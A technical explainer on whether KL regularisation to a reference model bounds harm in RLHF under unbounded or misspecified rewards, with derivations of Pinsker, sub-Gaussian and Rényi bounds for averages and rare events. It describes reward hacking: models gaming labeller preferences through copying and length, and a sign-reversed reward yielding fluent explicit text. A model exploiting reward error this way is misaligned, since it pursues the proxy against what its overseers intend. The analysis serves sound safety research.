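# Does a KL budget to a reference model guarantee safety when the reward is unbounded or misspecified?

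## How a KL budget enters the training of language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers start with a model that already writes fluent text, fit a second model to predict which responses people prefer, and then train the first model to score highly on those predictions. Most versions of the method also keep the trained model close to the starting model. Developers usually measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions, and a KL budget is a cap on that divergence. The budget is appealing for safety because a trained model that differs little from an acceptably behaved starting model should also behave acceptably. How far that inference holds depends on what the reward gets wrong and how large the reward can become.

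### Preference data and the reward model

A language model is a policy, written π, that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Training changes these probabilities. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard sequence in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations, which are good responses written by people. They then show raters pairs of responses to the same prompt and record which one each rater prefers, since comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. In one of the survey's examples, the prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", while another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The rater prefers the second answer. The label records only that preference, not whether the rater cared about the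 name, the advice or both.

A reward model turns many such labels into a score r for any prompt and response. It commonly assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). A gap of zero between the scores gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices probable. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, proves that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary.

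In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to short summaries of Reddit posts and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. They built the reward model by adding a layer that outputs a single number to a summarisation model. They then trained the summariser with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that samples responses from the current policy, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Human judges preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only on demonstrations.

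PPO restricts how far each update can move from the previous policy, but this restriction is separate from a KL budget. A thousand small steps can end far from the start, and measuring the total distance requires a comparison with a fixed reference model, π_ref.

### Proxy reward, true utility and the error between them

Training raises a proxy reward, U, but the designers want true utility, V, which training never observes directly. The difference X = U − V is the reward error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) use this decomposition in *Catastrophic Goodhart* and argue that a learned reward always has some error, because of insufficient data, human biases and other factors. The subtraction makes sense once V is on the same scale as U. Any constant left over for a prompt cancels when we compare two policies on the same prompts, which is the comparison that matters for a KL budget.

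Some of the error is already in the labels. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four texts. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, against 25% for random choice, but with the hired labellers only about 40% of the time. They told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy in summaries but did not mention copying. The trained model copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles, and the labellers still preferred its output to the human-written summaries in 96% and 84% of cases. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers had judged a different notion of quality from the one the researchers intended. A reward model that fitted those labels perfectly would still have had a large X. Stiennon and colleagues later supervised their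 labellers much more closely and reached 77% agreement with them on pairs, slightly above the 73% the researchers reached among themselves. Better supervision reduces this part of the error, but some remains because people who disagree about a quarter of the pairs do not share a single V that a reward model could fit.

The limited coverage of the reward model's training data adds further error. The reward model learns from responses that particular policies produced, and the policy in training then produces different ones. Zhao gives the example of length. Raters often prefer detailed answers because terse ones leave out important qualifications, so the reward model learns to use length as a predictor of preference, and the policy learns to write needlessly long answers. The correlation held in the comparisons but fails on the responses that optimisation selects.

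The size of the reward model's error also matters, and the architecture sets no useful limit on it. A typical reward model computes a list of numerical features of the prompt and response (4,096 of them in a model such as LLaMA 7B) and outputs a weighted sum, which is not restricted to a fixed range. The function σ does have a fixed range, but it is used only when the reward model learns from comparisons, and the policy trains on the raw score. The training loss doesn't limit the score either, because it keeps falling as the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses widens. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) therefore calls such rewards "unbounded by construction" and rejects the assumption of a bounded reward as unrealistic.

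Kwa and colleagues note that a model with a finite context window accepts only finitely many inputs, so its scores technically have a maximum. But nobody knows that maximum or has seen the string that attains it, so it is of little use in a guarantee. How quickly extreme scores become rare is what matters in practice.

### What the divergence measures

For a single prompt, the KL divergence of the new policy from the reference model is

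KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

where the sum runs over all responses y. The ratio inside the logarithm, the likelihood ratio, is the factor by which a response has become more probable. The divergence is the average of its logarithm over responses drawn from the new policy, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives A with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01, and training raises the probability of B to 0.10, which lowers A to 0.90. A contributes 0.90 × log(0.90/0.99) = −0.086 to the KL divergence and B contributes 0.10 × log(0.10/0.01) = 0.230, for a total of 0.144 nats.

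Swapping the two distributions gives a different number, 0.071 nats, and the direction also affects which changes a budget permits. If the reference model never produced B, any policy that sometimes produced B would have infinite divergence from it. If training instead eliminates B, KL(π‖π_ref) is only log(1/0.99), about 0.01 nats, whereas the reverse divergence is infinite. A budget in the usual direction therefore tightly limits responses that are new to the reference model but only loosely limits the removal of existing ones. If B were a warning that the reference model gives once in a hundred responses, training could remove it with very little divergence. The limit on new responses is also less absolute than this example suggests, because language models give practically every string a probability above zero.

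This direction of the KL divergence also suits training because the average runs over the new policy's own responses, which are sampled during training anyway. Developers can therefore subtract a multiple of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from each response's score during training. In Mroueh's statement of the problem, the cap applies to the mean divergence over prompts, so a policy can satisfy it while moving much further from the reference on a few prompts.

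### A cap and a price

A KL budget in the strict sense is a constraint. The capped problem is to maximise E[U] subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ Δ, where E[U] is the average proxy reward under the new policy and Δ is the budget. Developers more often use a penalty, and maximise

E[U] − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

Here β sets a price per nat. It does not say how many nats the policy will use.

Both problems have a solution of the same form:

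π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( U(y)/β ).

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective, so the marginal value of probability must be equal across responses. That marginal value is U(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), up to a constant. Setting it equal for all y and solving for π(y) gives the formula. In the capped problem, a multiplier replaces β and, if the cap binds, takes the value that makes the divergence equal Δ. The formula also requires the weights to have a finite sum, which they always do when U is bounded.

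In the two-response example, suppose B scores one point more than A. The optimum multiplies the odds of B by exp(1/β). With β = 0.417, that factor is 11, and B rises from 1% to 10%. If the reward model overrates B by one further point, the factor becomes 121 at the same β, B rises to 55%, and the divergence grows from 0.144 to 1.85 nats. Under a cap of 0.144 nats, B would have stayed at 10% however much the reward model overrated it. A larger error in U therefore moves the policy further under a penalty, but not under a binding cap. Statements about "training with KL regularisation" often fail to distinguish the two, which matters for any guarantee that assumes a known divergence.

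Ziegler and colleagues found that training runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, and for some tasks they adjusted β during training to reach a target divergence. Their targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment, on continuations of 24 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At 10 nats, responses sampled from the new policy are, in the geometric mean, about 22,000 times more probable under that policy than under the reference model. They also compared trained policies with an estimate of the exact optimum and found a significant gap after two million samples, which longer training largely closed. The formula therefore describes the optimum that training aims for, and a given model may fall some way short of it.

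In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the same formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(U/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. They treat exp(U) as the probability that a text meets the goal. If U is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, then with β = 1 the optimal policy is the reference model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Maximising the penalised objective is the same as minimising the divergence of π from the posterior.

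This reading explains well why penalised training keeps a model's fluency and variety, since conditioning a distribution preserves the relative probabilities of texts that score equally. It is less reassuring about errors in the reward, because a Bayesian update on wrong evidence yields a wrong posterior, and Korbak and colleagues accept that a reward model is always a proxy. Their derivation also treats exp(U) as a probability, so U can never exceed zero. Subtracting the maximum score ensures this when the reward has a known maximum. A reward with no upper bound has no maximum to subtract, so exp(U) can no longer be interpreted literally as a probability.

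The formula also applies to systems without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, a widely used alternative, trains the policy directly on comparisons. Zhao shows how this method solves the formula for the reward, so that U(y) equals β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) up to a constant for each prompt. This implicit reward still comes from the same fallible comparisons.

### Two jobs for one term

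One of the two reasons people use a KL term is to keep training stable and the output varied. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, and Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse would occur even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the KL term from their sentiment task, the model produced ungrammatical strings of cheerful words. They had asked raters to judge only style in such tasks, so they relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic.

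The KL term is also meant to protect against reward error. Stiennon and colleagues say that it keeps outputs from drifting too far from those the reward model saw in training. Kwa and colleagues say its main purpose in RLHF is to limit the consequences of reward-model errors, and Liu and colleagues recommend it when rewards are noisy or misspecified. The argument is plausible because the reward model has data near the reference model but must extrapolate to score outputs far from it.

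The fact that a KL penalty keeps text fluent is only weak evidence that it protects against a misspecified reward. Ziegler and colleagues describe a coding error that reversed the sign of the reward, and also reversed the sign of the KL penalty in a way that preserved the pull towards natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so overnight the model learned to write nothing else, even from innocent prompts. The result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The experiment used a KL penalty rather than a cap, and a reversed reward is an extreme case of misspecification, but the regularisation still kept the text fluent while U and V pointed in opposite directions.

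The change in true utility that training brings about is

E_π[V] − E_ref[V] = (E_π[U] − E_ref[U]) − (E_π[X] − E_ref[X]),

where the subscripts name the policy that produces the responses. Developers can measure the first bracket on the right. The second is invisible to them, and a rising U is compatible with any value of it. The divergence, for its part, is a fact about probabilities alone and contains no information on which responses are good. For a utility of known range, a small divergence does limit how far the expected value can move, but that conclusion draws on the range as well as on the divergence. So the question is which claims about V, as opposed to U, follow from a bound on KL(π‖π_ref), and what else one has to know about the reward, the utility and the reference model before they do.

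## The guarantee for bounded rewards

A small KL divergence limits how far the average of any bounded quantity can move. Let f be a function that assigns a number to each response, and suppose all its values lie in an interval of length B. Then

|E_π[f] − E_ref[f]| ≤ B · √( KL(π‖π_ref)/2 ).

If f is 1 for a polite response and 0 for any other, B is 1. At a divergence of 0.02 nats, the right-hand side is 0.1, so if 70% of the reference model's responses are polite, between 60% and 80% of the new policy's responses are too. The proof shows which assumptions the guarantee needs.

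### Deriving the bound

The starting point is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which holds for every function f:

E_π[f] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref[exp f].

The proof reweights the reference model by exp f, which gives the policy π_f(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(f(y)) / E_ref[exp f]. The divergence of π from π_f is KL(π‖π_ref) − E_π[f] + log E_ref[exp f]. KL divergence is never negative, so rearranging gives the inequality. The two sides are equal when π = π_f. This policy has the same form as the optimum of KL-penalised training, with f in place of U/β, so the inequality is tight for a policy trained optimally to raise f.

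The inequality is useful only if E_ref[exp f] is finite and not too large. Hoeffding's lemma takes care of this when f has range B. For any positive number λ,

log E_ref[ exp( λ(f − E_ref[f]) ) ] ≤ λ²B²/8.

As a function of λ, the left-hand side has value zero and slope zero at λ = 0. Its second derivative is the variance of f under the reference model reweighted by exp(λf). Because f stays within an interval of length B, this variance is at most B²/4, which it reaches when half the probability is at each end of the interval. Integrating this bound twice shows that the left-hand side is at most λ²B²/8.

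Now put λ(f − E_ref[f]) into the Donsker–Varadhan inequality in place of f, apply Hoeffding's lemma and divide by λ:

E_π[f] − E_ref[f] ≤ KL/λ + λB²/8.

This bound holds for every positive λ and is tightest at λ = √(8·KL)/B. Both terms then equal B·√(KL/8), and their sum is B·√(KL/2). With B = 1 and a KL of 0.02 nats, λ is 0.4 and each term is 0.05.

Repeating the argument with −f limits how far the average can fall, so the bound applies to the absolute value of the change. *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2020) also obtains a two-sided bound from f and −f, but with λ fixed at 1. For a single response with B = 1, that choice would give a bound of 0.145 at a divergence of 0.02 nats, and 0.125 even if the two policies were identical. Choosing λ to suit the divergence makes the bound shrink to zero as the divergence does.

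A budget usually applies to the mean divergence over many prompts, and the bound still holds for this average. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (2026), a paper on RLHF with delayed feedback, applies the square-root bound to each state separately, then uses the fact that an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average. The function f needs range B only within each prompt. However, the resulting bound limits only the average change across prompts. A mean of 0.02 nats can come from 2 nats on one prompt in a hundred and no change on the rest, and 2 nats is enough to change the behaviour there almost completely.

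### The same result from Pinsker's inequality

Most papers reach the bound through the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses. Pinsker's inequality relates it to the KL divergence:

TV(π, π_ref) ≤ √( KL(π‖π_ref)/2 ).

Turning the reference model into the new policy means moving probability from some responses to others. The total amount moved is the total variation distance, TV. Moving a unit of probability changes the average of f by at most B, so the average changes by at most B·TV. Pinsker's inequality gives TV ≤ √(KL/2), so the change is again at most B·√(KL/2).

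*A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) proves Pinsker's inequality both through Donsker–Varadhan and by a more elementary argument. The elementary proof divides all responses into two groups, for instance polite and not polite. Grouping only discards information, so it cannot increase the KL divergence, and it is enough to prove the inequality for two outcomes. If the new policy gives the first group probability p and the reference model gives it q, the inequality becomes 2(p − q)² ≤ KL, which follows by integration because x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4. This 1/4 is the largest possible variance of a yes-or-no quantity, a fact that Hoeffding's lemma also uses.

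The factor of one half under the square root is the best possible. Canonne compares a fair coin with a slightly biased one and shows that the ratio of KL to TV² tends to exactly 2 as the bias shrinks. The bound is much looser when the reference probability is far from one half. In the previous section's example, training raised the probability of response B from 1% to 10%, with a KL divergence of 0.144 nats. TV was 0.09, whereas the bound allows up to 0.27. Because TV is symmetric, the bound also holds with the reverse KL, which was 0.071 nats in that example and lowers the limit to 0.19.

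### Rewards without a fixed range

The range B entered the proof only through Hoeffding's lemma. Any other limit on log E_ref[exp(λ(f − E_ref[f]))] would do in its place, and Mroueh, who considers bounded rewards unrealistic, uses this to replace the range with a condition on tails. A reward r is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ² if, under the reference model,

log E_ref[ exp( λ(r − E_ref[r]) ) ] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ.

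Roughly, extreme scores are no more common than under a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The same choice of λ as before now gives

|E_π[r] − E_ref[r]| ≤ √( 2σ² · KL(π‖π_ref) ).

A reward with range B is sub-Gaussian with σ = B/2, and substituting this value gives the earlier bound. The sub-Gaussian bound is exact if the reward is normally distributed under the reference model. Reweighting the reference model by exp(λr) then shifts the whole distribution up by λσ² and produces a KL divergence of λ²σ²/2 nats, so a policy with a KL budget of 10 nats can raise its average reward by √20, or about 4.5, standard deviations.

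Mroueh's second condition allows for somewhat more frequent extremes. A reward is sub-gamma, with parameters σ² and c, if the limit λ²σ²/2 becomes λ²σ²/(2(1 − cλ)) and has to hold only for λ below 1/c. He requires this for both high and low scores. The bound then gains a term that is linear in the divergence:

|E_π[r] − E_ref[r]| ≤ √( 2σ² · KL ) + c · KL.

The extra term reflects gains that a policy can actually achieve. An exponential distribution of scores, in which each further point makes a score e times rarer, is sub-gamma on the high side with σ = c = 1. With a KL budget of 10 nats, the best policy raises the mean score by about 12.6. This is nearly three times the largest gain possible under a normal distribution with the same variance, and not far below the bound of 14.5.

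Kwa and colleagues prove a more general result. If a quantity is light-tailed under the reference model, its mean stays finite under any policy with finite KL divergence from that model, and the gain in the mean goes to zero as the divergence does. They don't give a formula for how fast the gain shrinks. The result does not extend to heavy-tailed quantities.

All of these conditions concern only the reference model. They don't require knowing what scores the new policy will receive, which helps because that policy does not exist until training ends. Sampling from the reference model gives some evidence about the tails of its score distribution, although samples rarely contain the largest scores.

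Mroueh's main corollary for RLHF is that the optimal policy under a cap of Δ nats raises the average reward by between zero and √(2σ²Δ). He proves a similar limit for best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. Under a mild condition on the reward, the procedure's KL divergence from the reference model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 10 that is 1.40 nats, so the average score can rise by at most 1.67σ. If the scores follow a bell curve, the actual rise is 1.54σ, which is close to the limit.

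### Applying the bound to U and to V

So far f has been an arbitrary function of the response. How useful the bound is for safety depends on the choice of f.

Mroueh's corollary applies to the reward being optimised, which in practice is the proxy U, and limits how much U can rise. He presents this mainly as a limit on what alignment can achieve. He stresses that a better training algorithm can't exceed it, and suggests that a reference model whose rewards have heavier tails would raise it. But limiting the rise in U doesn't guarantee safety, because it doesn't bound the change in V. Heavier tails could even make matters worse, because the additional high scores might come from the reward error X rather than from V.

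Now let f be V, and suppose that V has a known range B_V. Then

E_π[V] ≥ E_ref[V] − B_V · √( KL(π‖π_ref)/2 ).

This inequality does not involve U. It holds for every policy within the KL budget, including one deliberately built to do damage or one trained on a bad reward model. As long as the divergence is actually below the cap, average true utility cannot fall further than the bound permits, even if the proxy is biased, reversed or unbounded.

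Let V be 1 for a response that the labellers would find acceptable and 0 for any other. Under an enforced KL cap of 0.02 nats, the reversed reward that Ziegler and colleagues described could have lowered the share of acceptable responses by at most ten percentage points.

The reversed reward is also close to the worst case. Among policies with a given divergence from the reference model, the one with the lowest average V reweights the reference model by exp(−V/τ) for some positive number τ. Penalised training on −V would produce the same policy. An ordinary reward model, which agrees with V on most comparisons, will usually produce a much better policy, but a guarantee that assumes nothing about U must also hold when U is −V. A stronger guarantee requires assuming something about the error, for instance by applying the bound to X or, as Mroueh does, by relating the true reward's gain to the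 proxy's.

The guarantee also only compares the new policy with the reference model, so it doesn't rule out faults that the reference model already has. The cap limits how far V can rise as well as how far it can fall. Kwa and colleagues make this point about light-tailed utilities, for which a finite cap on KL divergence puts a finite upper limit on expected V.

Since training never observes V, its range has to come from a definition. The easiest choice is a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a careful panel would object to the response. Its range is 1, so the bound limits the change in how often the panel objects. But such a V scores a slightly rude answer the same as a dangerous one.

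### How small the budget has to be

If a utility has a range of 1, guaranteeing that its average moves by no more than d requires a KL divergence of at most 2d². Setting d to 0.1 allows 0.02 nats, 0.05 allows 0.005 nats, and 0.01 allows only 0.0002 nats. Halving the permitted harm therefore means cutting the budget to a quarter.

In the other direction the bound soon runs out. At 2 nats it equals 1, the whole range, and since the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 can never move by more than 1 anyway, it no longer excludes anything. Canonne calls Pinsker's inequality "totally and utterly useless" beyond that point. He recommends an inequality by Bretagnolle and Huber instead:

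TV(π, π_ref) ≤ √( 1 − exp(−KL(π‖π_ref)) ).

The right-hand side is always below 1. One proof starts from the overlap of the two policies, Σ √(π(y)·π_ref(y)). The square of this sum is at least exp(−KL), by the concavity of the logarithm, and at most 1 − TV², by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Combining these and solving for TV gives TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)). At small divergences, this bound is worse than Pinsker's by a factor of up to √2. *On f-Divergences* (2018) puts the crossover at 1.594 nats, above which Bretagnolle and Huber's bound is better.

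A bound only slightly below 1 guarantees little, and a sharper inequality might give a better one. *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound* (Koolen, 2020) finds the largest total variation distance possible at each divergence. As in Canonne's proof, two outcomes are enough, and the problem reduces to numerically minimising a function of one variable. The last column of the table comes from evaluating Koolen's formula. All figures are for a utility of range 1.

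| KL divergence (nats) | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber | Largest possible shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.627 | 0.486 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.795 | 0.664 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.865 |
| 6 | 1.732 | 0.9988 | 0.9975 |
| 10 | 2.236 | 0.99998 | 0.99995 |

Even a tighter inequality cannot give a useful guarantee at 6 or 10 nats, the targets Ziegler and colleagues used, because some policies within those budgets move the average reward across almost its entire range. One such policy restricts the reference model to a set of responses that it produces with probability exp(−KL). With a budget of 2 nats, the policy can therefore always show a behaviour that the reference model shows 13.5% of the time.

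These are worst cases, and actual policies can do much better. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* combines Pinsker's inequality with a slightly weaker form of Bretagnolle and Huber's, 1 − ½·exp(−KL), and uses whichever is smaller. In simulations on a small benchmark at three levels of divergence, this combined bound exceeded the actual distance by about a factor of ten when the divergence was small, while the Bretagnolle–Huber part was tight at large divergences. The factor of ten was measured only on that benchmark, so a developer who wants to claim it for a language model would need evidence about the particular policy as well as its divergence.

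### The cap that a penalty implies

The guarantee for V requires a numerical bound on the KL divergence, and a KL penalty provides one only if the proxy reward is also bounded.

Suppose that U has range B and that the trained policy scores at least as well as the reference model on the penalised objective. This is a modest requirement, since training normally starts from the reference model and is supposed to improve on it. The reference model has zero divergence from itself, so its score is just E_ref[U], and

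E_π[U] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) ≥ E_ref[U].

Rearranging gives KL ≤ (E_π[U] − E_ref[U])/β. The gain in U cannot exceed its range, so KL ≤ B/β.

An error in the reward can raise the implied cap. In the two-response example, the scores differed by one point and β was 0.417, so the implied cap was 2.4 nats, of which the optimal policy used 0.144. When the reward model overrated response B by a further point, the range of U doubled, the implied cap rose to 4.8 nats and the policy used 1.85.

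The bound on KL is tighter when β is large. The gain in U is also at most B·√(KL/2), and substituting this into the same inequality gives KL ≤ B²/(2β²), which is smaller than B/β once β exceeds half of B. A policy that maximises the penalised objective exactly has a KL of at most a quarter of that, B²/(8β²). To guarantee a KL within 0.02 nats without assuming exact optimisation, a developer would need a β of five times the entire range of U. The average proxy reward could then rise by at most a tenth of its range, which leaves very little room for optimisation.

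If U has no bound and nothing is known about its tails, no such cap exists. Suppose the reference model gives one response with probability exp(−100), and that response scores s higher than all the others. The optimal policy multiplies that response's odds by exp(s/β). For any fixed β, a large enough s outweighs the penalty and makes the response nearly certain, and the divergence approaches 100 nats.

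Light tails can replace a bound on U. If the proxy is sub-Gaussian, the gain is at most √(2σ²·KL), and the same algebra gives KL ≤ 2σ²/β². If the proxy is sub-gamma, it gives KL ≤ 2σ²/(β − c)², but only when β > c. For exponentially distributed scores of scale c, E_ref[exp(U/β)] is infinite when β ≤ c, so the formula for the optimal policy no longer defines a probability distribution. A proxy with a heavy upper tail has this problem at every β.

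Developers can avoid the difficulty by bounding the proxy, for instance by passing the raw score through the function σ(t) to keep it between 0 and 1. Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded or light-tailed reward function can prevent the failure they describe. Developers can also measure the divergence after training and use that value in the guarantee for V. The guarantee then doesn't depend on how the policy reached that divergence, but developers learn its size only after training.

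### When the utility includes disasters

Bounding the proxy does not bound the true utility V. Suppose ordinary responses have a utility between 0 and 1, while a few conceivable ones, such as working instructions for a weapon that someone then builds, have a utility of −1,000. The range of V is then 1,001, so at 0.02 nats the bound allows average utility to fall by about 100. Guaranteeing a fall of no more than 0.1 would require a budget of about 0.00000002 nats, which is too small for any useful training.

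Only the low end of the scale causes this problem. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) gives a one-sided form of the argument, which uses E_ref[exp(−λ(f − E_ref[f]))] to limit how far an average can fall. Because of the minus sign, unusually low values dominate the expectation and unusually high ones have little effect. Applied to V, this bound does not restrict how good the best responses can be, but it does require the reference model's bad responses to become rare quickly enough as they get worse.

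A response that occurs with probability q and has utility L below the average contributes q·exp(λL) to that expectation. Making the response ten times rarer divides its contribution by ten, but making it ten times worse raises the exponential factor to the tenth power. If q is one in a million and L is 1,000, the contribution reaches 1 at λ = 0.014. The bound therefore depends heavily on the lowest utility the chosen scale allows, and it can become vacuous if utility has no lower limit.

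The bound B·√(KL/2) is even more pessimistic because, apart from the KL, it depends only on the gap between the best and worst outcomes. It does not account for how rarely the reference model produces a disaster, which considerably affects how likely a rare disaster can become under a given KL budget.

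## What a budget allows for rare harmful events

Many safety requirements concern the probability of a rare event rather than an average. If the reference model gives working instructions for a weapon once in a million responses, a developer wants to know how often the new policy might give them. A KL budget limits this probability more tightly than Pinsker's inequality does, but a budget of 1 nat can still let it rise from one in a million to nearly one in ten.

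### The two-outcome limit

An event is any set of responses, such as all those that contain working weapon instructions. Let p be its probability under the reference model and q its probability under the new policy. As in the proof of Pinsker's inequality, sorting responses into two groups cannot increase the KL divergence, so

q·log(q/p) + (1−q)·log((1−q)/(1−p)) ≤ KL(π‖π_ref).

The largest q that a budget allows is the one at which the left-hand side equals the budget. A policy reaches this q by multiplying the reference model's probability of each response in the event by q/p and of every other response by (1−q)/(1−p), so p and the divergence alone can't give a tighter limit.

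If a harmful response has probability p = one in a million under the reference model, its probability q under the new policy can reach about 1.2% at 0.1 nats, 9.5% at 1 nat and 76% at 10 nats. The required divergence is so small because it is an average over the new policy's own responses. At q = 9.5%, a harmful response has become 95,000 times more probable, and the logarithm of that factor is 11.5. Only 9.5% of responses contribute this amount, which adds 1.09 nats to the average, and the remaining responses, now slightly less probable, bring the total down to 1. Making the event certain requires exactly −log p, as *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) notes, which is 13.8 nats for one in a million.

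This limit is tighter than the earlier guarantee when the utility scale includes disasters. If a disaster has a utility of −1,000 and the budget is 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows average utility to fall by about 100. But if the reference model produces disasters once in a million responses, the new policy can produce them in at most 0.29% of responses, which lowers average utility by at most about 2.9.

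A rarer event gets only a little more protection, because p enters the KL divergence through its logarithm. With a budget of 1 nat, lowering p from one in a million to one in a billion reduces the largest possible q from 9.5% to 5.9%. Keeping a one-in-a-million event below ten in a million requires a budget of about 0.000014 nats. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that KL regularisation ensures that very bad outcomes which are unlikely under the reference model remain very unlikely, but this is true only for tiny budgets. Their preference for KL divergence over total variation distance is better supported, since a cap of 0.095 on total variation lets any event gain 9.5 percentage points, however rare it was.

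Ordinary training can reach the worst case without anyone intending harm. Suppose the reward model scores every response in the harmful event s points above all other responses. The optimum of KL-penalised training then multiplies the odds of the event by exp(s/β), which gives the event the highest probability the KL budget allows. Raising a one-in-a-million event to 9.5% requires s to be 11.6β, or about 1.2 points when β is 0.1.

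### Capping the likelihood ratio

A cap on the likelihood ratio controls rare events much better. If π(y) ≤ e^k · π_ref(y) for every response y, adding up both sides over the responses in an event gives

q ≤ e^k · p.

With k = 1, the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise to at most 2.7 in a million. A ratio cap of e^k also keeps the KL divergence within k nats, because the average log-ratio cannot exceed the maximum. But a KL divergence within k nats does not guarantee a ratio cap of e^k. In the worst case above, a policy with a KL divergence of 1 nat had a log-ratio of 11.5 on the harmful responses.

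In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) use the same inequality to limit how often a model reproduces a copyrighted work. Their reference is a "safe" model trained without the work, and the event is an output substantially similar to it. They expect the safe model to produce such an output only by chance, with a probability that shrinks exponentially with the work's length, so even a large multiple of that probability is small.

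They also ask when a KL cap would do nearly as well. Suppose that, for responses drawn from the new policy, the log-ratio stays within a fraction ε of its mean except with probability δ. If the mean is at most k, then

q ≤ e^((1+ε)k) · p + δ.

(Vyas and colleagues measure k in bits, so their factor is a power of 2.) Responses with unusually large ratios together have probability at most δ, and the ratio cap applies to the rest. But a safety case has to address those rare exceptions. In the 1-nat worst case, either δ is at least 9.5%, or ε is so large that the first term alone reaches 9.5%. To use this result, a developer has to show that the log-ratio is rarely far from its mean, and the KL divergence doesn't measure that.

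A system can enforce a ratio cap when the model is in use. It draws a response y from the trained policy, computes log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and discards the response and draws again if the value exceeds k. If it discards a share ν of responses, the remaining ones become more probable by a factor of 1/(1−ν), so the final cap is k − log(1−ν). For example, discarding half the responses adds 0.69 to k.

The cap restricts good responses as much as bad ones. If the reference model finds the correct proof of a theorem once in a million attempts, a policy with k = 1 will find it at most 2.7 times in a million. Harmless changes also count toward the cap. A policy that adopts a friendlier tone may make each word only slightly more probable, but over a long response these small factors multiply into a very large ratio. Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019) find a ratio cap "untenable" in many applications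 in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, because it rules out every alternative whose tails are heavier than the reference's.

### Rényi divergence as an intermediate measure

The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

D_α(π‖π_ref) = (1/(α−1)) · log E_π[ (π(y)/π_ref(y))^(α−1) ].

The Rényi divergence of order α raises the likelihood ratio to a power before averaging, which gives large ratios more weight, even when they occur rarely. It approaches the KL divergence as α falls to 1, and the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio as α grows without limit.

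The corresponding limit on an event, which *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) states in an appendix, is

q ≤ ( e^(D_α) · p )^((α−1)/α).

The bound comes from writing q as the sum of ratio times reference probability over the event, then applying Hölder's inequality to separate the sum into one factor that depends on the ratios and another that depends on p. At α = 2 the exponent is one half, so q can grow to about the square root of p. As α approaches 1, the divergence shrinks, but the exponent goes to zero, which weakens the bound. The best order therefore depends on the policy and the event, and a developer who can estimate the divergence at several orders may use the smallest limit.

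The table gives the limits for an event that the reference model produces once in a million responses. Each entry is the highest number of occurrences per million responses.

| Size of the cap (nats) | Cap on KL divergence | Cap on Rényi divergence, α = 2 | Cap on the log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2,900 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 12,000 | 1,100 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 95,000 | 1,600 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 760,000 | 150,000 | 22,000 |

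The Rényi column uses the general bound, which is loose for small caps. At 0.02 nats, the true maximum is about 140 per million. The same number of nats is a stricter limit in columns further to the right, which matters when comparing values across a row. For example, the worst-case policy under a 1-nat KL budget has an order-2 Rényi divergence of 9.1 nats, so a 1-nat Rényi cap would exclude it.

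Statisticians who study rare events similarly use different divergences for different quantities. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) uses KL divergence for ordinary probabilities and averages but Rényi divergence for rare events. Birrell and colleagues explain that a rare-event bound needs control over all the moments of the log-ratio, while KL divergence controls only the mean.

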